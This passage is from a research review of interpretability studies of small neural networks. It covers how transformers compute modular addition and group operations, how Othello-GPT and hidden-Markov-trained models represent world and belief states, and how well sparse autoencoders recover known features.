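Networks can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle in the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%. Adding three more, which work best for the pairs that the first three handle badly, restored it to 100%.

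The extra factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza algorithm, the correct answer's logit depends on a − b, whereas in the Clock it is the same for every pair. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the main circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The ordinary transformer's logits did not depend on a − b in this way.

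Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers in which a setting between 0 and 1 controlled how far the attention could vary. Low settings produced the Pizza and high settings the Clock, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came at a higher setting. The researchers suggest that widening a network improves its linear layers more than its attention. Some networks may also use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another.

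Most of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, so some of the others may have had nearly circular embeddings. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. The networks varied this much even though the task and the training data never changed, and a researcher who had reverse-engineered only one of them would have had no reason to suspect it.

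*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. A prime modulus cannot be split into smaller ones, so each frequency instead picks out a set of roughly suitable answers, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Predicting the effect of changing a particular activation still requires knowing which of the two algorithms the network uses.

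### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five items, where combining two means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that small networks use the same method to combine elements in any group.

In their proposal, matrices represent the elements of a group, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the one Nanda and colleagues described. For S₅, the network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each candidate c. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest for the correct c.

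In a network trained on S₅, the traces for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only these traces reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for the method in networks trained on seven groups. However, networks that started from different random weights differed in which sets of matrices they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues used the term "weak universality" for this pattern, in which the general method recurs but the particular features vary.

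Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole block of permutations called a coset. For example, one coset contains all the permutations that move a given item to a given place.

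The simplest of these neurons track whether a permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Two even or two odd permutations combine to make an even one. Suppose a neuron receives +1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. The total is zero exactly when the result is even. Other neurons receive values that cancel when the result has a particular item in a particular place. Five items and five places give 25 possible pairings, and knowing which ones hold identifies the permutation.

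If this account is right, the network only has to detect whether each total is zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should therefore not hurt performance, and it actually lowered the loss. The matrix account did not predict this improvement. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons made no difference, while reversing only one reduced the accuracy from almost 100% to zero. The traces that Chughtai and colleagues had found in the logits fit both accounts, because the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the trace.

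In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) thought both accounts had missed part of the structure. They found that the networks learned a small set of vectors and that the matrices only rearranged this set, which connects the matrices to the cosets. To test the explanation, they turned it into a program that examines a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the guaranteed accuracy will be low.

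The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of Wu and colleagues' S₅ networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Deriving an accuracy guarantee from an explanation is a more demanding test than showing that a formula correlates with the logits. Their own explanation is incomplete for many of the networks, since more than half fell short of the 95% guarantee.

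### Why training finds waves

None of this explains why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks through training and describes the result as a majority vote among waves whose phases have aligned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that existing theory of this kind assumes waves suit the task, because it begins by writing the weights as waves. The paper instead starts from the distribution of the training examples to study which patterns the first weight updates will strengthen.

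Networks trained only to add do not always represent numbers as waves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, the way numbers were split into tokens determined whether Fourier structure appeared. When each number was a single token, the model could solve the task in several ways, and the representation it learned depended on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

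### Arithmetic in large language models

Large language models also represent numbers with waves, whose periods suit decimal arithmetic, but it is much less clear that they combine the waves as the small networks do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that each represents a number as a point on a helix. One part of the representation increases steadily with the number, and the other parts go round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Activation patching suggested that in one model, GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

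Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix for a + b as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. But the Pizza also ends with a representation of a + b, so finding one does not distinguish the two algorithms. Checking whether the strength of the representation depends on a − b, as Zhong and colleagues did, would be more informative.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku divides the work differently. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the size of the sum, another determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and combining the two gives 95. The second group adds modulo 10, but apparently by looking up pairs of digits rather than by rotation. *Close enough?* (2026) cites related work by Zhou and colleagues (2024), in which MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and attention layers use faster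 waves for the remainders. It also cites a study of ten-digit sums in which errors tend to be off by one, because noise pushes the signal for a carried digit over a boundary.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. On this view, many neurons each favour answers that fit a simple pattern, and the right answer is the one that the most patterns support. For example, the paper classifies one neuron in layer 30 as favouring results between 4 and 6. This account may conflict with the helix less than it seems to, because a neuron that is active on one part of a circle of period 10 would, by itself, look like a rule about the last digit. But if the neurons share no such geometry, their patterns would be separate rules.

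Questions about hours, days and months are the closest comparison with the small networks, because their answers wrap round. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B answers them by using waves to do ordinary base-10 addition and then converting the sum. For the month five months after October, it would compute 10 + 5 = 15 and then map 15 to March, rather than add directly on a circle of 12 months. The paper traces the addition to 28 neurons that the model reuses for all three kinds of question. The small transformers had only one modulus to learn, whereas a model that already has a general method for adding numbers has little need for a separate circle for each modulus. The paper analyses only this model, so others may add directly on the smaller circle.

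## Transformers trained on board games and hidden Markov processes, from 2022

Some toy tasks, unlike modular addition, depend on something that never appears in the input. The transcript of a board game, for example, lists the moves but doesn't show the board. A network that predicts legal moves has to work out the position of the pieces or find some substitute for it. The experimenter can calculate the position after every move with a short program, so every recorded activation comes with a label.

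These tasks are also relevant to a dispute about language models. Some researchers argue that the models learn only surface statistics, a long list of correlations between tokens. Others think they also learn a world model, a representation of the process that produced the text.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips every straight, unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour, and each move must flip at least one disc. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

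Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. It had eight layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. The input did not include the rules or show which squares were neighbours. One version was trained on about 80% of a collection of 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

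The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the layers.

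| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer MLP | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The two-layer probe made about one mistake per board on the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

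To test whether the network used this representation, they edited it. They chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board from earlier positions in the sequence. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted both the wrong moves and the missing ones. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edits and 2.68 without them. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these boards, because it had never seen games that led to them.

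### Choosing the wrong variables

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reported a simpler explanation after working for about 20 hours with the weights Li and colleagues had released. The network does represent the board linearly, but it records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it is black or white.

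A linear probe cannot translate between the two descriptions. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour is then s × t, where 1 means black, and this product is not a linear function of s and t.

| Turn | Disc | s | t | s × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | Theirs | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
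| White | Theirs | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

A linear probe computes αs + βt + γ, which would have to be positive for the two black discs and negative for the two white ones. But its values add up to 2γ for each pair, so no choice of weights works. A two-layer probe succeeded because it can compute the product st.

The linear probe's error rate also fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of the other 47% would get about 23.5% of squares wrong.

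In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the new labels to train a linear probe that classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the residual stream, such as the "mine" direction for one square. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method, and the simpler edit is better evidence because it leaves far less room for an unrelated change that happens to work. They had to edit several layers to change the network's predictions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the linear representation affected the predicted move at certain layers, and that the network seemed to start using it about halfway through.

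Li and colleagues knew the exact position on every board, but they still had to choose which variables to describe it with. A linear probe can fail because the network lacks the information, stores it nonlinearly, or uses different variables from the ones the experimenter chose. Training the original probe only on Black's turns would have revealed this last problem, because "mine" and "black" mean the same thing on those turns.

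### How the network fills in the board

The linear directions helped Nanda and colleagues trace part of the computation. A square stays empty until a player moves there, so the attention heads in the first layer can identify the empty squares just by collecting the list of moves. A probe that distinguished empty from occupied squares was 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% accurate after them. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also had a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped.

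The network does not always compute the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they allowed 10% of the board to be wrong. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both methods.

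Interim results from a 2024 attempt to reverse-engineer the network suggest that it computes even the board representation using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might flip the disc on D3 when a player takes C3 and already holds E3. A person would apply one general rule along every line, whereas the network would need a separate version for each group of squares. The researchers couldn't rule out a general algorithm running alongside the local rules. A clear representation of the result does not imply a simple method for computing it, as with the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic.

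In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' representations to the Othello board without using labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features.

### Testing whether the world model is coherent

A network can choose legal moves without knowing much about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

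They therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. Both require a world with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for how each token changes the state.

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are legal after one and reject them after the other.

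They applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. They also had the networks play games in which a random legal move sometimes replaced the network's choice.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal games with 10% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

Despite its score of zero, the championship network has some representation of the board, since probes could recover about 90% of the squares. The compression test is very strict, because a move counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The comparison with random moves also favours the other network, which was trained entirely on them. Still, the order of the moves that led to a position should make little difference to the best next move, so these caveats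 are unlikely to fully explain the championship network's failure on compression.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in transformers that they trained on directions between intersections in Manhattan. In one network trained on random walks, nearly all of the next turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. The researchers also tested compression, which means recognizing that routes leading to the same state allow the same continuations. The network scored 100% when the test looked only one turn ahead, but 50% with longer continuations. When the researchers drew a map from the network's routes, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the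 result.

A network trained on shortest paths produced a valid route 99% of the time when it chose every turn, but only 6% of the time when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Its probe accuracy was 91%, so a researcher who relied on the probe would not have expected such a large drop.

Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about the seating of three people to test language models trained on text. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often accepted different further clues after two equivalent sets of clues. The eight models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, had compression scores between 0.08 and 0.53. The researchers examined only the models' answers to prompts, so the inconsistencies could come from mistakes in reasoning about the clues or from a faulty representation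 of the seats.

### Belief states

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but the tokens from a hidden Markov process usually leave some doubt about its state. At each step, the process moves between hidden states and emits a token, with fixed probabilities. An ideal observer who knows these probabilities keeps track of a belief state, which lists how likely each hidden state is given the tokens so far.

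*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The table gives the probability of emitting A while moving from one state to another.

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
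| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

If η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table for the letter x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. Multiplying by the table gives 0.2833 for state 1 and 0.025 for each of the others. The three values add up to 1/3, the probability of seeing an A. Dividing each by this total gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), so the process is probably in state 1.

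If the next letter is B, the same calculation with the table for B gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The opposite order would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). The belief state therefore depends on the order of the letters as well as their number.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three possible letters maps the whole triangle onto a smaller region of it. The possible second letters map those three regions onto nine smaller ones, and so on. After many letters, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

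#### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten letters of context. They recorded its 64-dimensional residual stream and calculated the correct belief state for every input. They then used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared on held-out inputs when the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which indicates that the regression was not just forcing arbitrary activations into the fractal.

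However, Mess3 cannot show that the network represents more than the probabilities of the next letter. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.11375 + 0.65875η₁, where η₁ is the probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. The belief state is therefore a linear function of the next-letter probabilities, and a network trained to predict letters has to compute something equivalent to those probabilities anyway.

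In Shai and colleagues' second process, different belief states can give the same next-bit prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and one who knows that the second comes next both give 0 and 1 equal chances, but they hold different belief states and make different predictions about later bits. In the trained network, distances between the represented points matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). This is better evidence that the network keeps information about the future beyond the next token. The regression worked only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers, because no single layer contained the full pattern.

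Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-written weights that solves this second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They also acknowledge that they tested only whether their network's activations contain the results of Bayesian updates, not whether the network performs the updates.

A transformer can't easily follow the update formula one token at a time. The network for Mess3 would have to apply ten updates in sequence, but it has only four layers, each processing all positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) address this problem and explain geometric structures in transformers as the result of constrained belief updates.

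### Several hidden processes at once

A belief state can become very large when the data come from several processes. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. The observer needs 242 numbers to give a probability for each combination, since the probabilities add up to 1 and the last follows from the rest. But the observer can instead keep a separate belief state for each process, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers.

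As a smaller example, suppose two hidden coins are independent, and an observer gives the first a 0.9 probability of showing heads and the second 0.6. The observer can calculate all four joint probabilities (0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04) from those two numbers, so keeping only the two loses no information.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five such processes. They merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so the network had no direct sign that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the residual stream. The predicted number was 10 if the network kept a separate belief state for each process, and 135 if it kept a single joint one. The network used two main dimensions for each process, roughly at right angles to those for the others.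 The results were similar when the residual stream was 480 numbers wide, which left ample room for the joint belief state.

The right angles are consistent with the experiments on superposition, in which networks shared dimensions only among features that were usually inactive. Here, all five processes are active at every step. The output layer may also encourage separate representations. The probability of a merged token is the product of five probabilities, so its logit can be the sum of five terms, one from each process.

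To test how strong this preference is, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token provides information about all five processes, while a random one provides none. The observer doesn't know which kind it has received, so uncertainty about one process becomes linked to uncertainty about the others, and keeping a separate belief state for each process loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near 10 with 20% random tokens, but with more noise they later used additional dimensions, which improved their predictions. Recurrent networks, which process one token at a time, showed a similar but less consistent preference.

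*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to agents that influence one another. It reports that transformers represent beliefs about each agent separately and that these representations affect the output, which addresses a gap in the 2024 work.

Researchers cannot calculate the correct belief states for a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden process behind English. The full belief state would also have far more dimensions than the residual stream. Separate representations would greatly reduce that number, and the 2026 paper by Shai and colleagues suggests that large models face strong pressure to use them. The 2024 paper cites indirect evidence from Pal and colleagues (2023), who found information about several future tokens in individual hidden states of transformers trained on natural language. Belief states would produce this result, but so would any mechanism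 that prepares for later words.

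## Testing sparse autoencoders on known features, from 2022

A linear probe can find the board state in Othello-GPT only because the experimenter can label every position. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels, so researchers can use them on language models too. Since 2022, researchers have tested them on activations with known features, and the results have become less encouraging as the tests have become harder.

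### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder converts an activation vector a, with m entries, into L latents, where L is usually much larger than m. It then rebuilds the vector from the latents:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b_d) + bₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Column wⱼ of W_d is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction when it is active. If the method works, each wⱼ matches the direction of one feature, and zⱼ is that feature's strength. Training minimises

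|a − â|² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ for each unit of activation. Researchers usually fix the length of every wⱼ at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking its latents and lengthening their directions.

The penalty can pick out the right directions when features occur separately. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time, at strength 1. A latent with direction (1, 0) rebuilds the first feature with an activation of 1. Two diagonal latents, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), can also rebuild it, but each must have an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the true direction. If the two features always occur together, the penalty is lower for a diagonal latent, because rebuilding the activation vector (1, 1) takes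 a total activation of 2 with the true directions but only 1.41 with the single latent (0.71, 0.71).

The penalty also makes latents too weak. For example, if one latent must reconstruct the number 2 and λ is 1, the loss (2 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 1.5. Several newer designs therefore control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training.

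### Scoring recovery

When the true directions d₁ to dₙ are known, researchers can compare them with the decoder's columns. The cosine similarity of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean-max cosine similarity finds the most similar latent for each true feature and averages the results:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ (dᵢ·wⱼ)

Several features can share a latent under this score. One-to-one matching instead pairs each latent with at most one feature, chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, and averages the similarity over those pairs.

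Mean-max similarity and one-to-one matching can give different scores when an autoencoder merges features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the autoencoder has learned the latents (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first latent is the best match for both features, so the mean-max score is 0.71. Under one-to-one matching, one feature must be paired with the second latent, with a similarity of 0, so the score falls to 0.35.

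To test whether a latent is active on the right inputs, which neither score measures, researchers treat it as a detector for the feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent is active, and the F1 score combines the two.

### From synthetic data to a one-layer transformer

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an early test at the AI company Conjecture, described in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers thought an autoencoder might reconstruct these activations well from the wrong directions, and were slightly surprised when it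 recovered almost all the true ones.

The autoencoder recovered the features over a fairly wide range of settings. The L1 penalty could vary about tenfold, and the autoencoder could have up to eight times as many latents as there were features. If the penalty was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the features poorly, so reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose the penalty for a real network.

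Sharkey and colleagues proposed three signs to use instead. Latents that are never active suggest that the autoencoder has more latents than it needs. If the loss hardly changes over a range of penalties, that suggests penalties in that range are about right. Agreement between autoencoders of different sizes suggests that they have learned the right directions, since the researchers reasoned that there are many ways to learn the wrong directions but only one way to learn the right ones.

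These signs worked on the synthetic data but were inconclusive for a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Even the largest autoencoder had no inactive latents, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different directions. The researchers tentatively inferred that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing this number because readers took it too seriously, and he strongly suspected that the autoencoders needed more training.

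#### Towards Monosemanticity

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The researchers had first tried to train networks without superposition by making the neurons' activations extremely sparse. The neurons were still polysemantic, because responding to more than one feature can lower a network's loss even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common features, only one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾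 ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it is on for two of the features, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues left the transformer unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 in detail. They deliberately used a weak method because a more powerful one might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot extract. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

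They argued that the typical latent was interpretable, and that several latents they examined closely had specific effects on the output and did not correspond to any neuron. But they had no list of true features to check against. They looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same approach, and other researchers soon scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

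### A test with board games

Board games provide a middle ground between synthetic activations and language models for testing autoencoders. The activations come from a trained transformer, but a program can list the properties of every position. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used chess and Othello models in this way to measure progress in training autoencoders. One candidate feature in the chess model is the presence of a knight on f3.

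Another report from the same year gives its result in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. The autoencoders did much worse than a linear probe, which can read almost the whole board from the same network. However, a board position is not very sparse. About 47% of the squares in the Othello data were occupied, or around 30 discs on a typical board. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each disc would need about 30 active latents to describe the board alone. It could use fewer if each latent stood for a common arrangement of several discs. The low count may reflect the mismatch between Othello and the sparsity assumption as much as it reflects how well autoencoders find sparse features.

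### When sparsity favours the wrong answer

Real concepts often form hierarchies, in which one feature occurs only when another does. Every golden retriever is a dog, for example. Suppose the parent feature, "dog", is active on half of all inputs, and the child, "golden retriever", is active on 40% of those, or 20% of the total. An autoencoder with two latents can give each feature its own latent, or it can use one latent for "dog and golden retriever" and the other for all other dogs.

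| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate | Active latents, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Another dog | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Golden retriever | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both versions can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparser one has the lower loss. The encoder can easily implement the sparser version. If the features have strengths p and c, both equal to 1 when active, the first latent only has to compute ReLU(p − c), which is zero for a golden retriever. The L1 penalty also favors this version. With the two directions at right angles, the combined latent needs an activation of 1.41, so the average total activation is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 for separate latents.

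Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. It could mislead someone using the autoencoder to monitor a model. The "dog" latent misses 40% of dogs and has an F1 score of only 0.75, but it looks like a perfect feature because it has exactly the right direction and is never active without a dog.

#### Feature hedging

When an autoencoder has too few latents, correlated features cause a different problem, which researchers call feature hedging. Suppose the autoencoder has only one latent for the same two features, active at strength 1 whenever there is a dog. If the latent's direction is purely "dog", the reconstruction always leaves out "golden retriever", and the average squared error is 0.2. Adding 0.4 of the "golden retriever" direction makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate for other dogs but more accurate for golden retrievers, and the average squared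 error falls to 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.12.

The latent's direction is now a mixture of the two features, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true "dog" direction. Mixing them would not help if they were independent, because the presence of a dog would not make the other feature more or less likely.

Reconstruction error alone causes hedging, so removing the L1 penalty does not prevent it. Adding latents should reduce hedging, but an autoencoder with enough latents to separate the two features can absorb one into the other.

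### SynthSAEBench

Researchers had studied absorption and hedging on separate, small synthetic datasets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included the causes of both in SynthSAEBench, the dataset of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions described in the first section.

To create correlations, the program draws a number gᵢ for each feature from a normal distribution and activates the feature if gᵢ exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature, which is active 40% of the time, and 3.29 for the rarest, which is active 0.05% of the time. Each gᵢ is a weighted combination of 25 random numbers shared by all features and one unique to that feature. Features with similar weights on the shared numbers tend to be active together. This method takes about 410,000 weights, whereas a full table of correlations would have 268 million entries. With the standard settings, the correlation between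 two features' gᵢ is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative.

The hierarchy produces much stronger relationships between features. It has 10,880 features in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. The program sets a child to zero if its parent is inactive and allows at most one child of each parent to be active. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.

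#### Which designs did best

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs: the standard L1 autoencoder, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Each had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. They made the autoencoders this narrow because they assume a language model also has more features than any autoencoder has latents.

A Matryoshka autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each input several times, using only its first 128 latents, then the first 512, the first 2,048, and finally all 4,096. This pushes general features into the first group and should discourage absorption. If a "dog" latent among the first 128 didn't fire on golden retrievers because a later latent covered them, the first group would reconstruct those inputs poorly on its own.

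Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 scores and the best one-to-one matching, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction, but its latents scored poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between and performed almost identically. This pattern mostly held when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features or the depth of the hierarchy. The main exception was that the standard L1 autoencoder had the best matching when each feature's strength varied a great deal.

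The best F1 score for an autoencoder was only about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. Unlike the autoencoders, the probes were trained with labels, but their scores show that the activations contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly.

#### Reconstructing noise

A Matching Pursuit autoencoder selects its latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. This seems like an improvement because each choice takes the previous ones into account.

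Good reconstruction does not show that the chosen latents correspond to features that were present. With the pentagon of features in two dimensions, every vector in the plane lies within 36° of one of the five directions, so the first subtraction leaves at most 59% of its length. The remainder is at right angles to the direction just used and therefore within 18° of another, so each further subtraction leaves at most 31% of the remaining length. After three steps, less than 6% of the original length is left, even if the vector was random noise.

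The same thing seems to happen on a larger scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increased the overlap between features. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its matching and F1 scores fell. The other designs reconstructed the activations less well. A researcher working on a language model, where only reconstruction is easy to measure, might well have taken Matching Pursuit's better reconstruction for progress.

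#### Agreement with language models

The benchmark reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders do the reverse.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.
- Supervised probes detect concepts better than latents do.
- Allowing more latents to be active raises recall and lowers precision.

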